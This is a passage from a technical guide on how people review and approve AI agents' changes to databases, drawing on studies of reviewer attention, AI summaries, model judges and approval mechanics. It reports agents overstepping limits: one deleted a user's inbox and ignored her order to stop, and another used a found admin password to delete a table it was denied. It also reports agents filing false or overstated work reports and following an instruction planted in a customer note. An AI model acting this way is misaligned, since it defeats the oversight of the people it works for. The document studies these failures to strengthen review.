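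Another group of 35 first wrote rules for four kinds of action, including deletions and spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The assistant still carried out 60% of the unrequested actions in this group. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they said yes two times out of three. Yan assigned some later recruits to this group without randomising, so the exact difference between groups may not be reliable. A rule such as "ask me about deletions" only postpones the decision, which is another reason to use the fixed limits described earlier, such as "no deletions", that settle it in advance.

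User reports suggest that approvers often see too little to make a sensible decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the script. The sample includes only people who had a problem to report, so it doesn't show how often approval fails.

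Sometimes the user doesn't get to decide. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

The database equivalent of an uninformative prompt would be:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2023-01-01';
```

A data diff shows whether a proposed change would delete 40 customers or 40,000, but it doesn't help users who have turned approval prompts off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners decide about permissions, argues that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and not necessarily because their trust has grown. A single review of the finished change at least replaces hundreds of small interruptions with one decision.

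### Rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In a typical experiment, participants look at a series of screens and say whether each contains a target, such as a letter T among many Ls. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of screens with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Professionals have the same difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

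In the customers change, the 60 erased credit limits are 0.75% of the modified rows. If Wolfe's result carried over exactly, a reviewer would recognise about 70% of them, the same rate as in the sampling examples. A reviewer's sensitivity would also vary with how common errors are, so the same person might catch 93% of a terrible agent's errors but 70% of a good agent's.

Findings from visual search probably don't carry over exactly to diff review. Someone searching a screen can give up before looking at every letter, whereas someone reading a diff line by line at least passes over every row. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, used an eye tracker to distinguish targets people never looked at from targets they looked at but didn't recognise. Without any help, participants missed 32% of the targets, and they had never looked at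 a little over half of those. Reading row by row should reduce this first kind of miss, but it does nothing about the second. The first kind can also still happen within a row, as when a reviewer whose eyes stay on the country column overlooks an empty credit limit.

Becker and colleagues list several obvious remedies that have failed in the laboratory, including showing people in real time which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at, splitting each screen in half, and making people wait before answering. An Approve button that stays grey for ten seconds is therefore unlikely to help much. The evidence on having a second person search is mixed.

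Reviewers may miss rare errors mainly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion about rare search targets in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after recording how often the minds of 60 people drifted as they searched for rare or common targets. If they are right, a reviewer needs breaks more than instructions to be careful, but they didn't test breaks.

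### Long changes and late rows

Common advice limits a code review to 200 to 400 lines and 60 to 90 minutes. One source is AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which summarises a study that ended in 2006 and covered 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. Reviewers reported far fewer defects per thousand lines when a change had more than 200 lines.

This was an observational study, and the maker of the review program that supplied the data did the analysis. Large changes may contain fewer defects per line, for example because much of the code is copied. The evidence for the time limit is weaker still. The article mostly derives it from two other recommendations, a maximum of 400 lines and a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour, and adds that concentration is generally known to drop after 60 to 90 minutes.

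The evidence about the size of a change is better. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli gave 50 developers, nearly all professionals, one small and two larger code changes with planted defects. The developers found a larger share of the defects in the small change.

A longer code change is harder to understand because lines of code often depend on each other. Rows in a customers table are mostly independent, so the number of rows in a sitting matters mainly because reviewers get tired. At 5 seconds a row, a reviewer can check 720 rows in a one-hour sitting, so the earlier sampling plan of up to 860 rows could need two. The 720-row limit isn't based on an experiment, but a break takes little time.

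Baum and colleagues also measured working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind while using them. People with more of it were somewhat better at finding defects that required combining information from different places, but hardly better at finding others. The Georgia error is one of these defects if the reviewer has to look up the address in another table. Showing the city next to the country makes the error easier for everybody to find.

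Splitting a mixed code change into two pull requests reduced false alarms but did not help reviewers find more defects in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019). In the experiment, 28 developers and students reviewed the same change, either as one pull request or as two with one subject each. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the result makes sense because everyone had the same amount of code to read. Splitting the customers change into country codes, credit limits and deletions would mainly make it easier to reject one part and keep the others.

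The order of files in a diff can affect which defects reviewers find, even when the diff is short. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) planted two defects in a change of five small files, one in the first file and one in the last, and swapped the two files for half of the 106 participants. The odds of finding one of the defects were 64% lower when it was in the last file. If 60% of reviewers found it in the first file, for example, about 35% would find it in the last. The position of the other defect made no difference. The team also examined 219,476 real pull requests and found that later files received fewer comments.

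The five files together had only about 250 lines, fewer than the 300 rows in some of the samples discussed earlier. Most tools list a data diff in key order, so reviewers reach the newest customers last, with whatever attention they have left. It makes more sense to put the deletions and erased credit limits first and shuffle the rest. If two people read the same sample, each should get a different order.

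### Planting errors to measure sensitivity

Airports test their baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags. Screeners learn at once whether a weapon was real or projected, and those with low monthly scores must take more training. An organisation could test its reviewers of data changes in the same way and replace the guess of 0.7 with a measurement.

Planted targets may also improve the search. Becker and colleagues asked students to look for a T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which had one. In one version, they added 50 screens that always had a T and showed the students afterwards where it was. Students found more of the real targets in that version. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the share found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

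The benefit depended on what the team had planted. When participants had to look for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they found more Ts and no more Os. Eye tracking showed that they inspected no more items than before but looked first at the ones that resembled the planted targets, which may explain the result. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier version of the method also increased false alarms, but Becker and colleagues found no such increase.

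For the customers change, a colleague of the reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Draw the usual random sample of 300 rows from the diff.
2. Draw another 60 rows and spoil them, for instance by erasing a credit limit or replacing FR with FI. This makes one row in six a planted error, the same share as in Becker's first experiment.
3. Mix the 360 rows and tell the reviewer that some errors are planted, but not which.
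4. Afterwards, count how many of the 60 the reviewer found, and show them the ones they missed.

The extra rows take 5 minutes to read. If the reviewer finds 42 of the 60, the estimated sensitivity is 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.81. If the reviewer objects to none of the 300 genuine rows, up to 114 of the 8,000 modified rows could be wrong at a sensitivity of 0.7, and up to 140 at 0.57.

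The spoiled rows must exist only in the list the reviewer reads. If they are also on the agent's branch, somebody will eventually approve them by accident. The colleague should also report results separately for each type of error, because a reviewer might notice every erased credit limit but only half of the wrong country codes, and an overall average would not show the difference.

Like business rules, planted errors cover only mistakes that somebody has thought of. The best source of realistic planted errors is a list of mistakes that earlier reviews missed.

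### Who should review, and how often

Some of the common recommendations for reviewers rest on experiments and others only on plausible arguments:

| Measure | Evidence so far | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller changes | reviewers find a larger share of defects in code | tested on code |
| Separate subjects | fewer false alarms, no more defects found in code | tested on code |
| Serious changes first | helped with one of two defects in code | tested on code |
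| Planted errors | better search for letters, if they match the real targets | tested in the laboratory |
| A second reader | mixed results in visual search | tested in the laboratory |
| Sessions of an hour or less | vendor's observations of code reviews | not properly tested |
| A data owner as reviewer | associations in code review and a survey | not properly tested |
| Written expectations first | research on bias in other tasks | proposed for data diffs |
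| Rotation, checks on approval streaks, and approval-rate dashboards | none | only proposed |

Checklists have been tested on code. Horizons reports on a University of Zurich study in which they made the search for errors more efficient. Turning review into a game looks less promising. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) mentions an experiment with 183 students in which a review tool with game elements had no effect on the quality of their reviews.

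The data owner, the person in a company who is responsible for a table's contents, seems like the obvious person to review changes to it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates expert reviewers with fewer defects in released software. It also reports a survey of 239 practitioners about pull requests by AI. Respondents wanted a change to have a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence of testing and a named person who would answer for it later. The survey didn't test whether meeting these preferences leads to better decisions.

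One owner may not know enough about every column. In the customers example, the finance department could read the 60 rows with erased credit limits, and somebody in American sales could read a sample of the US addresses. Splitting the review this way takes no more total reading time than giving everything to one person.

The case for writing down expected numbers first comes from research on anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The Cisco study is a partial counterexample. Reviewers found hardly any defects in code that programmers had annotated with explanatory notes, which could have meant that the notes made the reviewers less careful. The analysts looked at 300 such reviews and concluded that the programmers had found their own mistakes while writing the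 notes. Even so, writing down five numbers takes a few minutes, and the reviewer can do it while the agent is still working.

Yu and colleagues propose, but did not test, rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's pull requests. If habituation grows with experience, four people who take turns should each become careless more slowly than one person who does everything. But if experience teaches reviewers what an agent tends to get wrong, rotation loses some of that knowledge. Rotation also conflicts with having data owners review changes, since a company may have only one person who understands its credit limits. A reasonable compromise is to keep the owner and rotate a second reviewer, who reads a separate random sample.

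Yu and colleagues also propose dashboards that show reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, alongside data on later defects. They suggest a second look at long runs of approvals too, although a long run isn't suspicious by itself. If 95% of an agent's changes deserve approval, a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving the next 20 in a row. Planted errors are a better way to tell careful reviewers from inattentive ones, because a reviewer who approves 20 good changes and finds most of the planted errors is evidently still reading.

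## Using AI-written summaries and AI reviewers

If people tire after a few hundred rows, a company has an obvious reason to let language models do some of the reading. The agent can describe its own change, a second model can summarise the diff, or a model can judge whether the change is right. The likely mistakes are different in each case:

| Model's job | What it works from | Likely mistake in the customers example |
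| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe its own change | the agent's record of its work | "converted all country names", with no mention of the 40 deletions |
| Summarise the diff | the changed rows | "standardised country codes", with no mention of the 60 erased credit limits |
| Judge the change | the task and the diff | accepts GE for Georgia, for the same reason the agent chose it |

### The agent's description of its own change

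In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers against the logs of the agents' work. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with only 1.7% of 23,247 descriptions clearly disagreeing with the code. But its score uses only the length of the description, the types of file it mentions and the kind of task. The score can detect that a description mentions tests when no test file changed, but not that a fix doesn't work. Even among clear mismatches, it found only 55% of those that people had identified in a sample of 600.

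The 37% is the more relevant warning for data changes, because only checking the result can refute a claim like "I converted all the country names." It isn't a general error rate, though, because the developers had chosen to record their sessions in public projects, and a report counted toward the figure if it contained even one bad claim.

The most common fault was describing the intention instead of the result. Yang's team also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent told a user that database tables would now exist before the program needed them. It had added code to create the tables, but that code discarded every SQL command because each one began with a comment. The user found out when they restarted the server and got the same errors.

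Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found a related pattern in more than 2,000 coding sessions. When agents followed their plans, their reports matched what they had done. The further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plans rather than their actions. The comparison is coarse, since it covers only the order of six types of action, such as reading and writing. Still, a reviewer should be suspicious of a report that repeats the original request almost word for word.

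Reports also leave things out. In the same study, the average report mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions. Many of the omitted actions were probably harmless, such as opening a file, and listing them all would make the report too long. But a DELETE statement is also a single action, and a report could easily omit it. Gong and colleagues classified 432 descriptions that disagreed at least partly with the code and found that 45% described changes that weren't there and 22% understated the scope of the change.

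Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested agents directly on databases, using small models that anyone can download. In at least 20% of the trials in which an agent did damage, it left no usable account of the damage, mostly because it had used up its allotted steps before writing a report. Of the reports that agents wrote, at least 4% missed or denied the change. Both figures are minimums because the scoring program failed to flag some misleading reports. Larger models may do better, but the advice to find damage with a diff rather than the agent's report applies to them too.

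An agent's admission of failure seems more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, all nine of the builder agents' unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete. The records didn't contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but a reviewer loses little by taking a report like "I could not convert 500 rows" seriously and checking one that says "all done". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents reported success despite broken tools or missing files.

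The agent's report can still contain information that no diff shows. In one trial by Kaya's team, the database refused an agent permission to delete a table. The agent then found an administrator's password in another table and used it to delete the first one. Its report said this plainly, but the diff would show only that the table was gone.

### A second model's summary of the diff

A second model that reads the diff starts from the result and isn't reviewing its own work. It can still copy the agent's view of the change if it is given the agent's report, so it's better to give it only the original request and the diff. The second model also can't point out the 500 unconverted names, because they aren't in the diff.

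There is little direct evidence on how accurate such summaries are for data. SmartDiff's labels for clusters of changes are one commercial attempt, but the company's tests don't show whether the labels help people. A check by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gives some idea of what to expect. They had a model list the intentions stated in 50 passages written by agents. Of the 171 intentions it listed, 33 weren't in the text, and it missed at least one clear intention in 9 of the passages. The model was a small one from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5), and newer ones may be more accurate, but 8,040 changed rows are much harder to summarise than a few sentences.

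A summary of the customers change can also be accurate but useless. "The agent replaced country names with two-letter codes" fairly describes more than 99% of the changed rows. Asking the model to list unusual changes as well would help, provided that it receives all of them. If the diff is too long and the program passes on only the first few hundred rows, a row with a wiped credit limit may be left out, and a reviewer probably couldn't tell from the summary.

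It is safer to give the model query results, such as the counts by column and the 180 pairs of old and new values, and ask it to explain them. The model then doesn't have to count anything, and the input is short enough to include every group.

Database rows can also contain text from strangers. Kaya and colleagues planted an instruction in a customer support note and asked agents to summarise recent notes. On MariaDB, agents that saw the instruction followed it in 26 of 54 trials. A customer could write "describe this change as routine" in an address field. A model that summarises rows should therefore have read-only access at most, and the reviewer shouldn't rely on its summary to reveal such instructions.

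### Model judges

A model judge returns a verdict, such as accept or reject. Its most serious weakness is that it may share the agent's errors. If both models have learned that GE is the code for Georgia and neither is given the city or state, the judge's verdict adds almost nothing. Using a model from another company may help with some mistakes, but probably not with this one, because it would lack the same information.

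AI judges can also be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether the logs supported each of 99 claims from agents' reports. The model accepted 67% of the claims, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected 7 that the person accepted. It came from the same family as most of the agents, but the comparison can't show whether that made it more lenient.

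A better prompt can help a model catch many more unfaithful claims. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a checklist based on the faults they had found earlier, it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their reports, compared with 60% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The checklist also reduced false alarms. The team warns that its own labels may share errors with the model, which would make the result look better than it is.

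#### A test with database queries

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, tested two small models as judges of SQL queries that the same models had written. Each model judged both its own queries and the other's. The study shows how a judge can seem excellent while being nearly useless. The queries only read data, so the study doesn't show how well a judge would assess an agent's writes.

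The team invented 24 business figures, such as January sales minus refunds, each with an old and a new definition. The old definition might subtract a refund in the month of the refund, and the new one in the month of the original sale. For each figure, each model wrote one query for each definition. The team checked each query against the definition it was written for, and also checked the old query against the new definition, as if a company had changed its rules but kept its queries. This gave 144 cases.

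To find the right verdicts, the researchers ran every query on 374 small sets of invented accounts. The query gave a wrong result on at least one set in 104 cases and was right on every set in 33. The other 7 remained undecided. The error rate is high partly because some cases tested an old query against a new definition, which it will often fail. Without those cases, 62 of 96 were wrong.

Of the 104 wrong queries, 43 gave the right answer on the current data, the one set of accounts that stood for the company's database at the time. A wrong query can do this whenever the data doesn't contain the case it mishandles. For example, a query that subtracts refunds in the wrong month still gets the right total if there are no refunds yet, as does a query that uses the exchange rate from the wrong day if all the rates are 1.

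The most common mistake was harder to spot because it didn't show up in months with refunds. The query subtracted total refunds from total sales. When there are no refunds, SQL returns NULL for their total, so the subtraction also gives NULL, which the query then replaced with 0. With sales of 500 and refunds of 20, it correctly gives 480, but with sales of 500 and no refunds, it gives 0 instead of 500.

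The judges received the definition, the request, the query and a preview of the current data. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, gave very different results with three prompts. The table also shows two methods that don't use a judge:

| Method | Wrong queries caught (of 104) | Right queries rejected (of 33) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge with a plain prompt | 103 | 29 |
| Judge with a checklist | 48 | 4 |
| Judge with a checklist and results on current data | 68 | 1 |
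| Comparison of results on current data only | 61 | 0 |
| Comparison of results on eight chosen sets of accounts | 101 | 0 |

With the plain prompt, the judge caught 99% of the 104 wrong queries, but only because it rejected nearly every query. With the checklist, the judge could reject a query only if it gave a concrete counterexample. This removed most of the false rejections, but also more than half of the correct rejections. The other judge, gemma-4-12b, still rejected 24 of the 33 correct queries when it had both the checklist and the results.

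If the same rates applied to the 180 pairs of country names and codes, one of which is wrong, the judge with the plain prompt would reject about 157 correct pairs, so the reviewer would still have to read almost the whole list. The judge with the checklist and results would reject about five correct pairs and have a 65% chance of catching the wrong one. Its rejections would help the reviewer decide which pairs to read first, but it would miss the error far too often for the reviewer to approve the rest unread.

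Running the query on current data and comparing its answer with the one the definition gives caught 61 wrong queries, so the best version of this judge added little. Running it on eight sets of accounts, which a program had chosen because different definitions gave different totals on them, caught 101. This method can't reject a correct query in this test, because it rejects a query only after finding a set of accounts on which the query gives a wrong answer. However, it needs an exact definition of the right answer, which many business requests lack.

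These were small models, and Yang's results suggest that stronger ones gain more from a checklist. Before relying on its own judge, a company should test it on past changes, including correct ones. The test should measure both how many bad changes the judge catches and how many correct ones it rejects, because the catch rate alone doesn't show whether the judge can tell them apart.

For a direct write, current data hides less, because the after state contains every row the agent changed. The problem returns when the agent's rule will run again on new data. A few invented customers can then serve as test data:

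| City | Old country | Correct code | Code from the agent's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | Georgia | US | GE |
| Tbilisi | Georgia | GE | GE |
| Munich | Deutschland | DE | unchanged |
| Lyon | France | FR | FR |

Somebody has to write down the correct codes, but this takes minutes and requires no judge. The same four customers can serve as test cases for every later version of the rule.

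### Meta's RADAR

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that combines a model judge with several other checks. It lets low-risk code changes skip human review or go live before a person reviews them. Over a year, changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% and the typical change roughly doubled in length, while the share that people reviewed within 24 hours fell.

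A change by Meta's coding agent has to pass these checks:

1. **Source.** The agent works from stored instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Over the previous 60 days, those instructions must have led to no production incidents, few reversals and few rejections by people. They must also have produced a minimum number of changes, and a daily cap limits how many more can go through.
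2. **Fixed rules.** Some code always needs a person, including open-source code and code subject to US rules on financial reporting.
3. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Instructions with a good record qualify if the change is among the safest 50%, and others only if it is among the safest 20%.
4. **Model judge.** A language model reads the code. It must put every part of the change in a safe category, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and a single sign of risk sends the change to a person.

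A change that passes goes live after a delay, during which somebody can still reject it. Mechanical edits by an ordinary program follow a shorter route, in which a person approves the program once and no model reads the individual edits. The default is stricter for changes written by people, and only the safest 5% qualify. Their authors can publish immediately and have a colleague review the code later. If the change meets further criteria, nobody has to review it.

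RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them live. Developers reversed its changes a third as often as others, and they caused incidents a fiftieth as often. The median time in review was 35% lower than for changes reviewed by people. (The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, which is impossible. Perhaps the other changes took over three times longer.)

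These results don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, the flagged changes would cause incidents more than 13 times as often as the rest, even with no difference in review. The rates also count all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't put live, which probably makes its results look better than they are.

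The evidence for relaxing the threshold is weaker. Meta raised it from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that this increased automatic approvals without harming safety. The paper reports a 60% approval rate after the change, but it doesn't give the earlier rate or separate incident rates for the two periods. The results do support the claim that a company with extensive testing can automatically approve many carefully selected changes without an obvious rise in incidents.

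### Risk tiers for data changes

A company could sort data changes in the same way:

| Treatment | Example for the customers table |
| --- | --- |
| Apply without review | an approved list of names and codes, run on new customers, with no flags |
| Apply now and review within a day | one new spelling added to that list, affecting at most 50 customers |
| Review before applying | deletions, changes to credit limits, new rules, and any change with a flag |

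The agent's change to the customers table belongs in the last row because it uses a new rule, deletes customers and changes credit limits. Once a person has approved a corrected rule, next month's run of the same rule could go in the first row, like the mechanical edits at Meta. Any name that isn't on the list would go to a person.

Letting changes skip review is safe only if the company knows how earlier changes turned out. Wrong data can go unnoticed for longer than faulty code, so a clean record could mean that nobody looked. People therefore have to recheck a sample of the changes that skipped review. The sample also has to be large enough, because by the rule of three, even 100 rechecked changes without a serious error are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%.

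A daily cap has to count rows rather than changes, because a single change can contain thousands of rows. Most companies don't have enough past changes with known outcomes to train a risk score, so they need fixed limits on deletions and unrequested columns instead. The middle row of the table makes sense only if somebody can still undo the change a day later, before the new value is used in an invoice or a shipment.

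The program that assigns the tier should use the diff, not the agent's description. Otherwise an agent could move its own change into a lower tier by describing 40 deletions as "cleanup".

### A review page for the customers change

The human reviewer needs a page that includes the models' text but can be used without relying on it. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent's report give, for each claim, the evidence for it and what remains unchecked. This is easier for a data diff than for most other work, because a query can test many of the claims.

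The top of the page shows the original request, "convert the country column to two-letter codes", and the numbers that the reviewer expected. Below that, the agent's statements (invented here) stand beside the computed results:

| The agent's statement | Computed result | Linked rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I converted all country names." | 8,000 converted, 500 still not on the code list | 8,500 |
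| "I used official codes." | all new codes are on the list, but 340 customers with a US state now have GE | 340 |
| "I changed no other columns." | credit_limit became empty in 60 rows | 60 |
| (no statement) | 40 customers deleted | 40 |

The last line appears because the page always shows the deletions, even if the agent doesn't mention them. This matters because a pull request can have a polished description and still leave reviewers unsure about edge cases, as Rahman and colleagues note. The GE result comes from splitting each group by US state, as described earlier.

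The second part of the page contains the summary by another model. That model doesn't write any numbers. For each sentence, it supplies a condition that selects the rows, and a program runs the condition and fills in the count. In these conditions, o is the old row and n the new one:

| Sentence | Condition | Rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "… customers with a US state changed from Georgia to GE." | `o.country = 'Georgia' AND n.us_state IS NOT NULL` | 340 |
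| "… customers lost their credit limit." | `o.credit_limit IS NOT NULL AND n.credit_limit IS NULL` | 60 |
| "… customers are missing from the new table." | `n.customer_id IS NULL` | 40 |
| "… other customers have a code instead of a name." | all other rows with a new country | 7,600 |
| Changed rows that no sentence covers | | 0 |

Clicking a number opens the rows behind it, with their city and state. The last line catches omissions. It would show 40 instead of 0 if the model had left out the deletions.

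A zero there doesn't prove that the summary is good, because the single sentence "the agent changed some customers" would cover every row. So the page should list the changed columns and the most common old and new values under each sentence, again from queries. If the model had described all 8,000 modified rows as code conversions, the line "credit_limit: 60" would appear under that description.

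The model can also write a faulty condition. If it wrote `o.credit_limit <> n.credit_limit`, the NULL bug would produce the sentence "0 customers have a new credit limit". This would contradict the 60 in the first table, which comes from a query that a person wrote and tested. A sentence can also misdescribe the rows that its condition selects, so the reviewer should open a few rows behind every sentence that affects the decision.

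Nobody seems to have tested a page like this, and Yang and colleagues say it is still unknown how their proposals affect people's decisions. A company could test whether the model's sentences help by removing them from the page for half of its reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half finds. If the sentences make no difference, the company can remove them for everyone and keep the queries.

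## Applying exactly what was approved

Suppose the agent has corrected its work on the customers table. The new version converts all 8,540 country names, deletes no customers and leaves the credit limits unchanged. A reviewer approves it at three o'clock, and a program updates the live table at six.

During those three hours, the agent might also edit the city names on its branch, while staff and customers keep editing the live table. If the program reruns the agent's SQL instead of copying the rows the reviewer saw, it will also convert the records of anyone who has registered in the meantime. For example, if 30 new customers registered through a form that doesn't ask for the US state, those from Atlanta will get GE, because the corrected rule relies on the state column.

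*Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry recording Alice's approval doesn't help, because it doesn't identify what she approved. The paper also notes that before agents, the person who approved a merge on GitHub usually held the login used to carry it out. Now an agent may hold that login while the person reviews the diff somewhere else, so the merge can go ahead without approval. In the paper's design, the program that makes a change first looks up the stored approval and compares it with what it is about to do.

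### Tying the approval to one diff

On Dolt, the approval can include the hash of the agent's last commit. DoltHub also offers a hash of the whole database, which covers triggers and stored procedures as well as tables. On other databases, someone can save the diff as a table, sort it by primary key and hash the result. Before applying the change, the program recomputes the hash and stops if it doesn't match the approved one. Comparing row counts isn't enough, because if the agent replaced FR with FI in one row after the approval, the diff would still have 8,540 modified rows.

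Payment law has a similar rule. When someone approves a batch of online payments, the code that confirms the approval has to be specific to the total amount and the payees, according to *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. One question sent to the European Banking Authority mentions concern about how to do this when a batch may contain thousands of account numbers, and another is about whether the payer needs to know about every payee. A hash of the list could tie the code to thousands of payees, but it wouldn't mean that the payer had looked at them.

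If the agent changes the diff after approval, the approval is void. GitHub can enforce a similar rule by withdrawing an approval when someone adds commits to a pull request. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports that in less than three weeks, GitHub withdrew 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where agents write much of the code. In 29 of those cases, the new commit brought the branch up to date with the main code. One engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort", but repeated requests to do so can get reviewers into the habit of approving without looking. If the approval is tied to a hash of the diff, it can stay valid when the diff is moved to a newer base version, as long as every row of the diff stays the same.

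Combining approved changes creates a new change, which needs its own approval. In October 2026, an agent at Bashi AI combined a stack of eight pull requests in 58 seconds by merging each of the upper seven into the one below it. Each merge altered the pull request below, so six of the seven had changed since they were approved by the time the agent merged them. An engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main code. The same approval is needed when an agent merges an approved change to country codes with an approved change to tax rates.

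Even an unchanged diff can become wrong. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an approved invoice whose vendor the company then blocks. A reviewer might also approve deleting a customer who has no orders, and the customer might place one before the deletion runs. The customer's row is still the same, so the hash still matches. It makes more sense for the program to rerun the queries that the reviewer relied on, such as a count of each customer's orders, just before it applies the change than to void approvals after every edit to the live data. In a busy company, no approval would last long enough to be used if every edit voided it.

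### Applying the stored rows

If the saved diff is in a table called approved_changes, the program can apply it in PostgreSQL like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE customers c
SET country = a.new_country
FROM approved_changes a
WHERE c.customer_id = a.customer_id
  AND c.country IS NOT DISTINCT FROM a.old_country;
-- continue only if the database reports 8540 rows
COMMIT;
```

The 30 new customers aren't in approved_changes, so the statement doesn't affect them. If somebody has changed a customer's country since the base version, the old value no longer matches and the statement doesn't update that row. If it updates only 8,538 rows, two of the approved rows have changed or disappeared, and the program should roll back and wait until somebody has looked at them.

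Stored values also make it harmless to run the change twice by accident. Suppose the task was to raise credit limits by 5%. Running the agent's formula twice would turn 5,000 into 5,250 and then into 5,512.50. With stored values, the second run would look for 5,000, find 5,250 and do nothing. *Beyond Approved Actions* adds another safeguard: each approval works only once. If a program crashes after it has started to use an approval, it needs a new approval.

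The number of updated rows doesn't include changes made by triggers or cascades in other tables. The program should therefore compare the whole database before and after the update and check that this diff has the same hash as the approved one. On Dolt, a quick first check is whether DOLT_DIFF_STAT reports 8,540 modified rows, 8,540 modified cells and no other tables. The check has to read the actual result. At Bashi AI, a script once recorded four merges as passing their tests because it looked at a summary status instead of the required test.

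The old values in approved_changes can be used to undo the change, at least for rows that nobody has edited since. DoltHub's *Revert Now Supports Conflict Resolution* (2026) shows what can go wrong when someone has edited a row. A restaurant employee lowers the price of beer from $8 to $6 by mistake. The manager, whose costs have gone up, then changes it to $7. Undoing the employee's mistake could mean going back to $8, or to $9 to keep the manager's increase. Dolt reports a conflict, which the article resolves by choosing $9. That is right only if the manager meant to raise the price by a dollar rather than set it to $7.

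If the agent deleted anything, reversing the change requires more than the old values of the changed column. To restore 40 deleted customers, the company needs their complete rows and any orders lost with them. The company also can't take back an invoice already sent with the wrong tax.

### When a customer edits a row during the review

Customer 23917 lives in Atlanta, and the agent's corrected rule gives this customer the code US. During the review, the customer moves to Tbilisi and updates the address. The live table still uses country names, so the country stays "Georgia":

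| Version | country | city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base version | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Agent's branch | US | Atlanta |
| Live table | Georgia | Tbilisi |

The right result would be GE and Tbilisi.

Gou and colleagues warn that replacing the live table with the agent's branch would lose this edit and all the others made during the review. A three-way merge compares the live table and the branch with their base version and keeps the changes from each. In Git4Data, a row conflicts if both sides changed it differently, even in different columns. The user chooses one of three conflict policies. FAIL cancels the merge, SKIP keeps the live row, and ACCEPT takes the agent's row. Dolt compares individual cells instead, according to DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020), and reports a conflict only if both sides gave the same cell different values or one side deleted a row that the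 other edited.

| Method | Customer 23917 | Other 8,539 rows | What needs a new review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git4Data, FAIL | Georgia, Tbilisi | not applied | rows that differ after the agent redoes its work |
| Git4Data, SKIP | Georgia, Tbilisi | applied | this row, once the agent has converted it |
| Git4Data, ACCEPT | US, Atlanta | applied | this row, before the merge |
| Dolt | US, Tbilisi | applied | this row, before the merge |

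None of the methods gives the right result. SKIP is the safest for this task because it applies only approved changes and leaves one row for later. ACCEPT overwrites the customer's new address in Tbilisi, although the reviewer approved changing "Georgia" to US only for someone in Atlanta.

Dolt produces a row that nobody has seen and gives no warning. The UPDATE statement above would do the same because it checks only the country. Comparing the whole old row would prevent this.

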